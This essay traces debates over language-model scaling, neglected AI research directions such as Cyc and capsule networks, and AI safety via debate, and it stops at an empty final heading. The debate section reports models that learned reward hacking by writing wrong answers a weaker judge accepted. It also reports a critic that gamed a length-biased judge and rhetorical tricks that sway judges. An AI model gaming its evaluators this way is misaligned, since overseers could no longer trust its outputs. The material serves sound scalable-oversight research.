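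Bender and Koller's main example is a thought experiment about an octopus. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the messages, and then impersonates one of the speakers. It can manage small talk, but when the other castaway describes a coconut catapult and asks for improvements, the octopus can only send a reply that once followed similar messages, such as "Cool idea, great job!" When a bear chases her and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, it can't help. Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the bear question as a prompt, and it generated "You're not going to get away with this!"

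Bender and Koller made the same argument about computer code. They said that a model trained on all the Java programs on GitHub, without ever seeing one run, could not learn what running a program does. Colleagues objected that the code includes unit tests, which list inputs with their correct outputs. Bender and Koller accepted that these tests could teach the model some meaning, but only if its developer had equipped it to recognise them.

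That reply is the weakest part of the argument. Ordinary text is full of similar material, such as answered questions and accounts of what happened when somebody tried something. Capturing the connections in these passages lowers the model's training loss, so nobody needs to point them out. Bender and Koller also thought that a model without meaning would have to memorise infinitely many replies, because people constantly have new things to say. But when OpenAI gave GPT-3 definitions of six invented words, such as "farduddle", to jump up and down really fast, the model used all six correctly. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2020), who was otherwise disappointed by the GPT-3 paper, thought it should have given this result the most prominence.

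The octopus paper appeared at the main NLP conference in July 2020, weeks after GPT-3. According to *To Dissect an Octopus*, it won the award for best paper on the conference's theme. Its practical prediction has failed, since current models can give sensible advice about both catapults and bears. Its claim about meaning is harder to test because it depends on how meaning is defined, and because developers now train leading models on images and let them run code. In the 2022 survey, 51 percent of respondents thought a model trained only on text could understand language in some sense, and 67 percent thought a model could if it also had images or similar data.

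Bender and Koller's warning about progress has held up better. Researchers who wrote grammars by hand, and later those who used statistics, also felt they were making steady progress until they met problems their methods could not solve. Rising benchmark scores therefore couldn't prove that scaling was the right direction.

### Flattening curves

Even people who liked the idea of scaling expected the gains to shrink. Gwern Branwen, the independent writer behind *The Scaling Hypothesis*, had thought it might be hard to justify growing models beyond about 100 billion weights. GPT-3 was well past that size, and its loss was still close to the trend from smaller models.

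The benchmark results gave a better argument for diminishing returns. In the comments under his 2020 post, nostalgebraist went through the GPT-3 paper's graphs one by one. On many tasks, including at least five of the six reading-comprehension tests, few-shot accuracy had mostly levelled off by the largest model and was still below that of fine-tuned systems. On several others, the results were too noisy to show a trend. Translation and some reasoning tests looked more promising. The average over all the tasks rose steadily, so it didn't show these differences.

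This was a fair reading of the graphs, but all eight models had trained on the same amount of text, and OpenAI had tested them only with prompts. The flattening could therefore have come from too little data or bad prompts. Chinchilla later showed how much a model could gain from more text.

Under the scaling laws, each further improvement required more compute than the last, so everyone agreed that returns diminished in that sense. They disagreed about how much the next improvement would be worth.

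### Reasoning and the last fraction of a bit

The same blogger, under the shorter name nost, later made a more careful case in *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021). He granted most of what the enthusiasts believed, including that loss would keep falling, perhaps until only the true randomness of text remained, and that a perfect predictor of text would have a large share of all human abilities. But he doubted that any affordable increase in scale would make models much smarter. If most of the important abilities depended on the last tiny fraction of a bit of loss, reaching them might take a hundred tenfold increases in scale.

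GPT-3's results did not settle whether scaling language models was worthwhile. When prompted, GPT-3 did about as well on most tasks as a fine-tuned BERT model 500 times smaller. Either prompting failed to bring out most of what GPT-3 could do, or the extra weights had added very little.

He also questioned whether few-shot learning involved much learning. Another blogger, janus, had found that without examples of French translation, GPT-3 often failed because it didn't attempt to translate. The examples seemed to help mainly by showing the model what the user wanted. In his earlier post, nostalgebraist had asked what a model could learn from the fiftieth solved sum in a prompt that it had not learned from the first forty-nine.

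nost based his own impression on reading tens of thousands of samples, many from a bot he ran on Tumblr. Larger models wrote sensibly for longer, but their failures were just as bad. In one GPT-3 summary of a Harry Potter film, Dumbledore is killed and later turns up in the hospital wing. He expected future models to stay weak at abstract reasoning compared with their other abilities, and thought little would come of it.

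Before publishing the draft, he added notes correcting parts of it. One concerned his claim that abilities almost never appear suddenly as models grow. Early results from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, included two tasks on which performance jumped at around 100 billion weights.

The forecast about reasoning was wrong, but the complaint about prompts was sound. In 2022 Branwen's follow-up essay, *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, reported striking gains from having models write out their intermediate steps and from training them further on their own output. So GPT-3-style prompts had understated what large models could do, as nostalgebraist had suspected.

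### Cost, and intelligence built from parts

Some researchers objected to what scaling would do to the field. If one training run cost millions of dollars, university researchers could not repeat the main experiments or try alternatives, and a few companies would decide what everyone studied. In the 2022 survey, 82 percent of academics said private firms had too much influence, compared with 58 percent of respondents in industry. Respondents who thought so were also more likely to say the field focused too much on scale.

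This worry has largely come true, but it is separate from whether larger models would work. A researcher could reasonably oppose spending public money on scaling and still expect it to succeed. Branwen answered that the sums were small compared with spending in other sciences. In 2020 he estimated that training models with trillions of weights would cost $10 million to $100 million.

DeepMind had plenty of computers, so cost can't explain its choice. By Branwen's account, it planned to invent the parts of intelligence one at a time, using the mammalian brain as a model. On this view, a system as capable as a rat would be most of the way to a human, because human language and logic are fairly small additions to a brain that already learns, explores and remembers. That made language seem a strange place to start. In a related view of their own field, 51 percent of the survey's respondents thought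 that some important problems would need strong assumptions designed by experts.

Commercial pressure kept DeepMind's plan from getting a clear test. After OpenAI's ChatGPT became a sudden success, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain and told the combined lab to focus on a competing language model, Gemini. According to *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, this ended work on Gato, a single DeepMind model meant to handle many kinds of task. Still, text prediction produced useful general abilities first, without anyone designing a module for each.

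### The Bitter Lesson

The best-known argument for scaling, Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), appeared a month after GPT-2. Sutton claims that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use a lot of computation have beaten methods that rely on human knowledge of the problem. He attributes this to the falling price of computing. In his account, researchers plan as if computers won't improve, and under that assumption, building in expert knowledge is one of the few ways to do better. This helps at first but then stops helping, and a simpler method overtakes it as computers improve.

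Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech and vision. The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Go followed the same pattern 20 years later. In a 1970s speech recognition competition, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. In vision, learned features replaced hand-designed ones. He names search and learning as the two methods that seem to keep improving however much computation they get.

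This was a good reason to expect something like GPT-3 eventually, but it was little help in deciding which project to fund in 2019. The essay doesn't mention language models or say how long to wait. Someone who had followed its advice in 1995 would have backed neural networks and waited 17 years for AlexNet. Using a lot of computation also doesn't guarantee success. For several years, researchers used programs to search through thousands of network designs, and Branwen now considers that work a waste compared with enlarging a standard model.

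The line between general methods and human knowledge is also less clear than the essay suggests. Sutton counts convolution as general, although it builds in knowledge of the geometry of images, as the digit results showed. Branwen adds that the lesson is "bitter for both sides". He found several old papers that had the right idea, such as training one model on several kinds of data. They lost to minor improvements on existing designs because they had too little data and compute.

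### Money, hardware and conviction

Branwen argues that OpenAI built GPT-3 first because its rivals lacked "the courage of their convictions". He thought they could have copied it fairly easily. As evidence, he pointed out in October 2020 that no model had come near it after five months.

Five months is a short time to plan, train and announce a model of that size, and laboratories don't always announce the models they train. A bigger problem for his explanation is that he admits he knew of no quantitative prediction of GPT-3's abilities. He also writes that he had never been convinced that text prediction could produce intelligence, because it might have needed more text than exists or an impossibly large model. If a sympathetic reader of the scaling papers had these doubts before May 2020, a research manager at Google could reasonably have had them too.

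OpenAI's supporters could cite a qualitative prediction. One reader told nostalgebraist that the GPT-2 paper had predicted that scaling up the same design would produce more general abilities, and that GPT-3 had confirmed this. Nostalgebraist replied that he would also have expected better scores, simply by extending the trend. Both could be right, because the prediction was vague enough to fit either modest or large gains.

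But a laboratory did not need an exact forecast to justify a run that cost about $5 million. To take invented figures, if it saw a 5 percent chance of a result worth $1 billion, the run would be worth $50 million on average, ten times its cost. Many long shots look good by this arithmetic, so a manager also needs a reason to pick one over the others. By early 2020, the smooth trends from smaller models were a good reason to pick scaling. Rivals were right to be unsure what a larger model would do, but they should have run the fairly cheap experiment to find out.

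Incentives probably explain as much of this as conviction does. Branwen describes OpenAI's choice as a startup's bet. OpenAI could not have beaten DeepMind at DeepMind's own approach, so it would have lost little by being wrong about scale. Google had profitable products and a respected research programme to protect. ChatGPT's popularity finally made Google change course, and Branwen had not foreseen that popularity either. In 2022 he predicted that the big companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models, and he later called this his most important wrong prediction.

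### Where scaling stands in late 2026

Scaling was correct in that it came to dominate the field and brought large gains. Reasoning, where most researchers expected the least progress, has improved a great deal. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent in September 2026 on a corrected version of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. In July 2025, the best model had solved about 5 percent of the original version.

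In 2020 *The Scaling Hypothesis* suggested that puzzles like those in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) might capture abilities that language benchmarks missed. The latest version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of interactive environments, all of which people can solve. When this version came out in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored under 1 percent. The ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7 percent on the standard test setup.

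These results don't show that training larger models to predict more text would have been enough. Developers now also train their models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, and let them reason at length before they reply. Sutton would count both as general uses of computation, but they go beyond the method that produced GPT-3.

Yann LeCun is the most prominent remaining critic. Language Log's *Chomsky and the origins of AI research* (2026) quotes a January *Financial Times* interview with him about leaving Meta, the limits of large language models and his new company. He does not share the linguists' objection, since he rejects Noam Chomsky's view that people are born with a capacity for language and says that "intelligence really is about learning". In September 2026 the French magazine Alliancy quoted him as calling language models "not a viable path" to human-level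 intelligence. If his company succeeds with a different kind of model, that would be evidence that scaling language models was not enough, but Google would still have been wrong to leave GPT-3 to OpenAI.

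## Neglected directions that did not come to dominate

LeCun held a minority view on neural networks in the 1990s and holds another on language models today. He was right the first time, which is some reason to take him seriously now. But other researchers have defended unpopular ideas for just as long without success. Anyone who looks only at neural networks and language-model scaling will greatly overestimate how often neglected directions succeed.

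### Cyc and hand-written common sense

Douglas Lenat started Cyc in 1984 at a research consortium in Texas. He had earlier written programs that applied rules of thumb to find new concepts in mathematics and new designs for circuits. Each program made good discoveries for a while and then ran out of useful rules. Lenat concluded that a program needs a huge store of common sense, and that people would have to write it down by hand.

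Lenat (1995) gives examples of everyday knowledge. You can usually see people's noses but not their hearts, and half a lump of peanut butter is still peanut butter, but half a table isn't a table. Books rarely state such facts because every reader knows them. Cyc's staff wrote them in a logical language, and an inference engine (a program that draws conclusions from stored rules) combined them. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes how Cyc flagged a possible case of insider dealing. A company's organisational chart showed that two people had once sat next to each other, and Cyc had a rule that people who sit next to each other know each other. A user can check every step of such an argument.

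Lenat expected Cyc to start learning by reading once it contained enough facts. In 1991 he thought this would take about 10 million, which he hoped to reach by 1994 or 1995. *CYC*, the summary of his 1995 paper, reports that the staff had by then entered about a million, after a hundred person-years of work. By 2017 Cyc had 24.5 million, but people still had to teach it.

*Obituary for Cyc* (2025) quotes the essayist Yuxi Liu's totals of about 30 million assertions, $200 million and 2,000 person-years. That is $100,000 per person-year and about $7 per assertion. Cycorp, which Lenat founded in the 1990s to continue the work, claims that Cyc received $100 million in its first decade alone. That is hard to reconcile with Lenat's own figure of a hundred person-years, since it would mean $1 million per person-year.

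*One Genius’ Lonely Crusade to Teach a Computer Common Sense* (2016) reports that the computer scientist Pedro Domingos called Cyc "the most notorious failure in the history of AI". *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) describes Cyc's reception outside Cycorp as lukewarm, possibly because the system was closed. Cyc also never became known for its results on a public benchmark, unlike convolutional networks, which had done so with MNIST.

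Cycorp now sells software for hospitals and supply chains. Shortly before Lenat died, he and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, proposed combining language models with a reasoner like Cyc, so that the system could explain its answers and trace each fact to its source. They acknowledged that inference is much too slow in a logic that can express anything people say in English, but said Cyc has ways around this. Knees (2026), in *Linas Labor*, a German newspaper's AI briefing, suggests that Cyc's rules could still be the key to more accurate models. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, wonders whether the rules of thumb in Lenat's early mathematics program might still be worth pursuing. Either could be right, but language models have meanwhile learned from text a great deal of the common sense that Lenat thought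 people would have to type in.

### Numenta and the theory of the neocortex

Jeff Hawkins, who co-founded the handheld-computer maker Palm, argued in his 2004 book *On Intelligence* that the neocortex works by remembering sequences and predicting what comes next. He founded Numenta in 2005 with Donna Dubinsky and Dileep George, according to the company's encyclopedia entry. Numenta's method, hierarchical temporal memory (HTM), is based on that theory.

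A typical HTM network has 2,048 columns of cells, and each input activates only 40 of them. Two random inputs would share about 0.8 columns on average (40 × 40 / 2,048), so inputs that share 20 are almost certainly related. Each cell also has connections to cells that were active a moment earlier. If enough of those were active, the cell predicts that its column will be next, and if the prediction is right, the cell fires and silences the others in its column. The same musical note therefore activates different cells in different tunes. HTM learns by strengthening the connections that led to correct predictions, without backpropagation.

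The Register's *Inside a big bet on future machine intelligence* (2014) reports that many prominent people in AI had read Hawkins's book, though some academics were suspicious of his ideas. It suggests that Numenta's technology might "trounce" that of Google, Facebook and Microsoft. So two years after AlexNet, a well-informed journalist still thought HTM might win. Investors were interested too, and had just put $40 million into Vicarious, a company George later started. Numenta is private and doesn't have to publish its accounts, so its total spending is unclear.

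HTM never came close to matching deep networks on images, speech or language. Numenta sold software that looks for unusual patterns in streams of data, and HTM's best-known good result was on a benchmark the company had built itself. In the early 2020s Numenta turned to speeding up ordinary neural networks, using the idea that only a few units need to be active at once. Hawkins's theory continues in a small open research project, but none of the leading AI models of 2026 uses HTM.

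Jeff Hawkins's hierarchical temporal memory (HTM) gave no advantage on the tasks AI researchers use to compare methods. Hawkins might not count this as failure, because he wanted a theory of the brain, and he told The Register that deep learning is "not a brain theory". HTM could still help to explain the brain.

### Capsule networks

Hinton, who had been right about neural networks, thought convolutional networks had a basic flaw. Their pooling layers, such as the subsampling layers in LeNet-5, throw away the exact position of each feature, so a network might classify an image as a face even if the mouth is above the eyes. *Hierarchical Object-Centric Learning with Capsule Networks* (2024) explains that losing these spatial relationships makes a network worse at recognising objects from new viewpoints.

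A capsule is a group of units whose outputs form a vector. The vector's length represents how likely it is that something is present, and its direction represents properties such as position and tilt. The network combines parts into wholes in three steps:

1. Each capsule for a part, such as a nose, uses learned weights to predict the vector of each larger object, such as a face.
2. The network adds up the predictions for each object, at first giving the parts equal weight.
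3. It gives more weight to parts whose predictions agree with the total, and repeats the sum a few times.

For example, if a nose and a mouth both predict the vector (0, 1) for the face, the sum has length 2, and the network recognises a face. If the mouth is upside down and predicts (0, −1), the two predictions cancel out.

In 2017 Sara Sabour, Nicholas Frosst and Hinton, all at Google, built a capsule network that misclassified 0.25 percent of MNIST digits. On digits shifted, stretched or rotated in ways that were not in its training data, it got 79 percent right, compared with 66 percent for the convolutional network they tested.

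Other researchers soon checked these claims. In *Pushing the Limits of Capsule Networks* (2021), a project they had written up at Princeton by December 2017, Nair, Doshi and Keselj noted that most of the evidence came from MNIST under favourable settings, and set out to try harder datasets. *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network* (2021) found that a convolutional network did much better than capsules on distorted images if it averaged each feature map over the whole image. This averaging discards even more positional information than ordinary pooling, so the result counts directly against Hinton's diagnosis. In *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale* (2023), Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues showed that Sabour's design did not build the hierarchy of parts and wholes that was the point of capsules.

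A few researchers still work on capsules, but the leading vision systems of 2026 don't use them. Capsules had Google's money and the best-known advocate in the field, so a lack of attention can't explain their absence.

### Layer-by-layer pretraining

Hinton also championed layer-by-layer pretraining, which is harder to classify as a success or a failure. Labelled images were much scarcer than unlabelled ones, so he, Bengio and LeCun all wanted networks to learn most of their features without labels. In 2006 Hinton and two colleagues pretrained a fully connected network that had a 1.25 percent error rate on MNIST, compared with about 1.4 percent for an SVM with no built-in knowledge of images. The result helped revive interest in deep networks.

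Pretraining on unlabelled data kept its advantage for only a few years. Cireşan and colleagues set their 2010 MNIST record without it, though they did distort the training images. Google's 2012 network that recognised cats learned from unlabelled video frames, but AlexNet won that year's ImageNet contest using only labelled images. AlexNet's designers left pretraining out to keep their experiments simple, though they wrote that they expected it to help. Vision researchers soon found they could do without pretraining.

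GPT-1 (2018) trained all its layers together during pretraining, so it did not use the 2006 procedure. But it did follow the broader idea of learning from unlabelled data first, which came to dominate language modelling.

Pretraining counts as a success if the direction is defined as using unlabelled data, but not if it is defined as training one layer at a time. Advocates can usually describe their idea broadly enough that it eventually looks right. Lenat, for example, would count as right for saying that machines need common sense.

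### Hinton's record

Hinton's other bets also had mixed results.

| Direction | Year of Hinton's work | Standing in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann machines, whose units switch on and off at random | 1985 | Rare in practice, but part of the reason for his 2024 Nobel Prize |
| Backpropagation | 1986 | Trains nearly all leading models |
| Layer-by-layer pretraining | 2006 | Abandoned, though the broader idea dominates language modelling |
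| Dropout | 2012 | A standard technique |
| Capsule networks | 2017 | A small research topic |
| Forward-forward learning, which replaces backpropagation's backward pass | 2022 | Experimental |

The table leaves out many of Hinton's ideas, so it can't be used to calculate his success rate. Still, he brought much the same judgement and stubbornness to backpropagation, where he was right, and to capsules, where he was apparently wrong. His support is a good reason to look at an idea, but his persistence is little help in predicting which of his ideas will work.

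### Why failures are hard to count

Successful directions get textbooks, prizes and interviews with the people who never gave up, but nobody writes the history of a failed direction, which usually ends when a student changes topic or a company closes. Even Cyc's history was nearly lost when Cycorp took most of its public documentation offline in the mid-2010s, and Liu had to reconstruct it from archives.

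The four cases here show that capable people can persist with a direction that doesn't win. They can't be used to estimate how often that happens, because they are all famous cases, Cyc for its high cost and capsules for Hinton's involvement. An estimate would require a list of neglected directions drawn up before anyone knew how they turned out.

### Papers recognised late

The nearest thing to systematic evidence comes from studies of "sleeping beauties", papers that attract little attention for years and then suddenly become popular. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, examined 22 million papers in the natural and social sciences. They drew a straight line from a paper's citations in its first year to its highest yearly total, and measured how far its actual citations fell below the line:

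B = Σ (ℓₜ − cₜ) / max(1, cₜ)

Here cₜ is the number of citations in year t, ℓₜ is the height of the line in that year, and the sum runs up to the peak. Suppose a paper gets no citations for ten years and then 20 in year 10. The line rises by 2 a year, so B is 0 + 2 + 4 + … + 18, or 90. If the same 20 citations come in year 20 instead, B is 190. A paper whose citations rise steadily from the start has a B of 0.

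Most papers had low scores, but there was no clear gap between ordinary papers and sleeping beauties. Many of the highest-scoring papers became influential more than 50 years after publication. Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on what is now called principal component analysis took more than a century to do so. Chance can't easily explain such high scores. When Ke and colleagues randomly reshuffled the citations between physics papers, the highest score was 30, while one real paper from 1951 scored 1,722.

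The physics papers with the highest scores fell into a few topics, and papers on the same topic had similar histories. Ke and colleagues suggest that a premature topic can fail to attract attention even when famous scientists introduce it, as with a 1935 paper by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen. *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019) traces the idea of premature discovery to 1972. *Influence Flowers of Academic Entities* (2019) lists conservatism, errors of judgement and the time a discipline needs to mature as recognised causes of delay. The literature on delayed recognition therefore includes both ideas that were missed and ideas that were premature.

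Van Raan (2015), in *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences*, reports that a paper's chance of revival falls steeply the longer it goes with almost no citations, but that the length of the wait matters less for papers that get a few. If the same holds for whole research directions, the revival of neural networks was less surprising than it seems, because engineers and psychologists had kept using them throughout. An idea that hardly anyone has cited for twenty years would have worse prospects.

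But citations don't measure whether a paper was right. *Influence Flowers of Academic Entities* describes a physics paper that an early study had used as an extreme example of a sleeping beauty. People in fields such as marketing then began citing it because they were writing about sleeping beauties. The studies also can't distinguish a good paper that nobody has noticed yet from a worthless one, so they show that late recognition happens regularly, but not what share of neglected ideas deserves it.

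### What the comparison with neural networks proves

Suppose a field has 100 neglected directions, 5 of them good, and the advocates of all 100 point out that people once dismissed neural networks too. This comparison doesn't raise any particular direction's chance of being good above 5 percent, because the advocates of the 95 bad ones also make it.

A feature helps identify good directions only if it is more common among them than among bad ones. Suppose 5 of 100 neglected directions are good, and 80 percent of the good ones and 40 percent of the bad ones have some feature, such as a strong result on a benchmark their advocates didn't build. Then 4 good and 38 bad directions have it, so the chance that a direction with the feature is good is 4/42, or about 9.5 percent. The feature doubles the odds from 5:95 to 10:95. To raise the chance to 50 percent, it would have to be 19 times as common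 among the good directions as among the bad ones.

Four such features, each twice as common among the good directions, would together raise the chance to about 46 percent if they were independent. They rarely are, because a direction with one good result attracts better researchers, who then get more good results. Counting each result separately therefore exaggerates the evidence.

Long persistence despite mockery is probably one of the weaker signs that a neglected direction will come to dominate. Lenat worked on Cyc for almost forty years, longer than neural networks were out of favour, and it did not come to dominate.

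### When a 5 percent chance is enough

Someone defending a neglected direction can reply that, like GPT-3, it could be worth funding even at a 5 percent chance of success. If pursuing it properly costs $10 million (another invented number), success has to be worth more than $200 million for the expected return to exceed the cost.

If success would bring only $100 million, funding all 100 directions loses money, but a cheap first test can change that. Suppose the test costs $200,000 per direction, 10% of the bad directions pass by luck, and the funder pays for the full programme only if a direction passes.

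| Policy (invented example) | Total cost | Expected return | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund all 100 directions | $1,000 million | $500 million | −$500 million |
| Test first; 80% of good directions pass | $155 million | $400 million | +$245 million |
| Test first; 20% of good directions pass | $125 million | $100 million | −$25 million |

The last row is a real danger. A funder who used Caltech-101 as the cheap test would have rejected convolutional networks.

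Capsules were easy to test fairly, since other researchers could train a capsule network themselves and compare it with a good convolutional one. Cyc was much harder to test, because Lenat predicted the important change only after millions of facts. At Liu's average cost, reaching 10 million facts cost nearly $70 million. But Lenat also predicted that adding knowledge would get easier as Cyc learned more, and a funder could have checked that along the way. By a later estimate, the cost stayed at about $5 per assertion from 1990 to 2010.

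## Debate and other alignment methods that waited for a testbed

Fair tests that need few resources have also been hard to find in alignment. In 2018 researchers at OpenAI proposed debate, a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Language models couldn't yet sustain an argument, so the first encouraging results with them came only in 2023. Like convolutional networks in the 1990s, debate needed technology that wasn't yet available. But the lack of capable models doesn't explain why progress was also slow on debate's theory and on tests that needed only people.

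### How a debate works

Developers commonly train a model on people's ratings of its answers. If a mistake is too subtle for raters to notice, the model still gets its reward and can learn to make more like it. Scalable oversight is the study of how to supervise a system whose work is too hard for its supervisors to check unaided.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed having a second model point out the mistakes:

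1. Two copies of a model see a question, and each gives an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
3. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the one who said the most useful true things.
4. The winner gets a reward and the loser an equal penalty. Training repeats this over many debates.

Suppose two debaters are advising a judge on where to go on holiday. One says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes two weeks. The judge only has to assess these points, not think of them.

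Counting prime numbers shows why this can be much easier than answering. Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,500 primes below one million, when there are 78,498. The judge can't count them, but can ask her for the number in each half of the range. If she gives the correct 41,538 for the lower half, she has to claim 36,962 for the upper half, which is two too many. Bob, who can count as well as Alice, tells the judge to look at the upper half. Alice then has to split that half in the same way, and the process repeats. After 20 splits she is making a false claim about a single number, which the judge can check.

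Irving and colleagues made this precise by replacing the human judge with a fast algorithm. An algorithm that checks a single answer can handle problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to verify. Judging a debate between perfect players lets it handle problems in PSPACE, a class that is believed to be much larger and that includes perfect play in a version of Go with a limited number of moves.

Real debaters aren't perfect and people aren't algorithms, so the proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. Later in 2018, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* raised the questions of whether this holds for statements that are hard to fact-check, and whether people can judge debaters more persuasive than themselves. Both questions are still open.

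### The first test, on handwritten digits

According to Quanta Magazine, language models before GPT-2 were too weak to test debate on, so Irving and colleagues used MNIST images of handwritten digits. Two debaters saw the whole image, while the judge, a small convolutional network, saw only the pixels they revealed. The honest debater named the right digit and the liar named a wrong one. They took turns revealing one pixel at a time, and the judge decided which digit fitted the revealed pixels better. Neither debater could lie about a pixel, but the liar could choose misleading ones.

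| Pixels revealed | Judge alone, random pixels | Debate, liar commits to one digit | Debate, liar can change digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |

The debate columns give the share of images on which the honest debater won. Debate helped in every version, but much of the gain came from making the liar commit in advance. The most successful lies were that a 5 was an 8 or a 4 was a 9, probably because debaters could reveal only inked pixels. If blank pixels had been allowed, an honest debater could have disproved an 8 by revealing a blank spot where an 8 has ink.

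The experiment supported the idea that a well-informed opponent can help a poorly informed judge. It couldn't show whether a trained model would learn to argue honestly, because the debaters were search programs that tried thousands of continuations before each move. It also couldn't show how a judge would handle vague, emotional or jargon-filled arguments, because the debaters used pixels as evidence instead of words.

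Irving and colleagues also built a website where people could debate whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog. In informal games, they found it very hard to lie, but they left proper experiments for later.

### Debates between language models

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions about science-fiction stories with a median length of about 7,000 tokens. Each question had one right answer and one tempting wrong one. The judge couldn't read the story, but the debaters could. They argued for three rounds and could quote from it, and a program marked which quotes were genuine. In a comparison called consultancy, the judge questioned a single model that argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time.

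| Judge | Question only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The debaters were copies of GPT-4-Turbo. They generated 16 versions of each argument and used the one that another model rated most persuasive. Making debaters more persuasive raised the judge's accuracy, while making consultants more persuasive lowered it. This was the most encouraging result, because it suggested that models that argue better help a judge find the truth when they have an opponent.

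But a judge who can't read the story gains a lot just from seeing the right quotes. A language model that read the story scored 92.5 percent, so the debate was partly a slow way to pass on evidence. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) therefore added tasks in mathematics, science, logic and image understanding where the judge saw everything the debaters saw. It covered nine tasks in total, with Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 as debater and several judges, most of them weaker.

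Debate beat consultancy overall, but consultancy is easy to beat because the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. Debate also beat direct answering when the debaters had an article the judge couldn't see. Without hidden information, the two judges that best represent a weak supervisor gained little or nothing from debate. The gain was barely significant for GPT-3.5 (p = 0.037) and not significant for Gemini Pro 1.0 (p = 0.1). The weakest judge, a small open model, did better without the debate.

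The results were more encouraging when the stronger model could choose which answer to defend. Judges were much more likely to notice a wrong choice when an opponent argued against it than when they heard only from a consultant, though they also rejected some correct choices. For training, catching the strong model's own mistakes is the more important ability.

### Theory and experiments in 2025 and 2026

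The prime-counting debate works because Bob can always find the half with the false number. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* describes a problem called obfuscated arguments, which Beth Barnes and Christiano identified in 2020. A dishonest debater gives a long, complicated argument that the honest debater can't briefly rebut. If the argument has 100 steps, one of them false, and neither debater knows which, the honest debater has a 1 percent chance of finding the mistake by picking a step at random.

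The original theory also allowed debaters unlimited computation. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed protocols in which an honest debater needs only a reasonable amount of computation, even against a dishonest one with vastly more. In 2025 they addressed obfuscated arguments with a protocol in which one model breaks a claim into parts and its opponent estimates how likely each part is to be true, so the opponent no longer has to find the single false step. The guarantees depend on assumptions about the arguments, and nobody yet knows how often real arguments satisfy them.

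In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer an explanation for the mixed experiments. They tested five pairs of models on programming problems and visual puzzles. The stronger model proposed an answer, then criticised it in a separate role. Compared with consultancy, criticism improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points for three pairs and made no difference for two. A single round gave almost all the benefit. Criticism helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the criticism instead of just summarising it. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the condition is easy to check before relying on debate.

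All these experiments used existing models, but debate was meant as a training method. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, using the verdicts of a weaker model, the judge, as the reward. Without a critic, the model soon learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted (reward hacking), and its accuracy peaked at 72.6 percent and then fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent and stayed near that level for much longer. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3 percent, so debate closed about 45 percent of the gap between that result and the peak without a critic.

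The stability is more useful than the extra 2 points. On a task with no known answers, developers can't see when accuracy has peaked, so they can't stop training at the right moment. But the result depended on limiting the critic to 150 words. In early runs without the limit, the critic also learned to hack the judge, which was biased towards length, by writing longer and longer criticisms, and it won almost every debate.

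Two studies from October 2026 tested human judges. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, chose little-known scientific topics and recruited judges so that about half began with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while consultancy didn't help. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, with 38 right before the debate and 53 after. In a group that size, 57.6 percent is only about 1.5 standard errors above the 50 percent expected from guessing. Debate corrected some false beliefs but didn't make the judges reliable. The results for language models as judges were mixed.

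Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In some debates, one side used jargon, padding, logical fallacies or repeated appeals to its opening points. These tricks moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not it was right. Ordinary rhetoric may have a smaller effect, because the researchers kept only debates in which the trick had already swayed at least one language model. However, training a model to win debates would also select for tricks that work.

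### What earlier investment could have achieved

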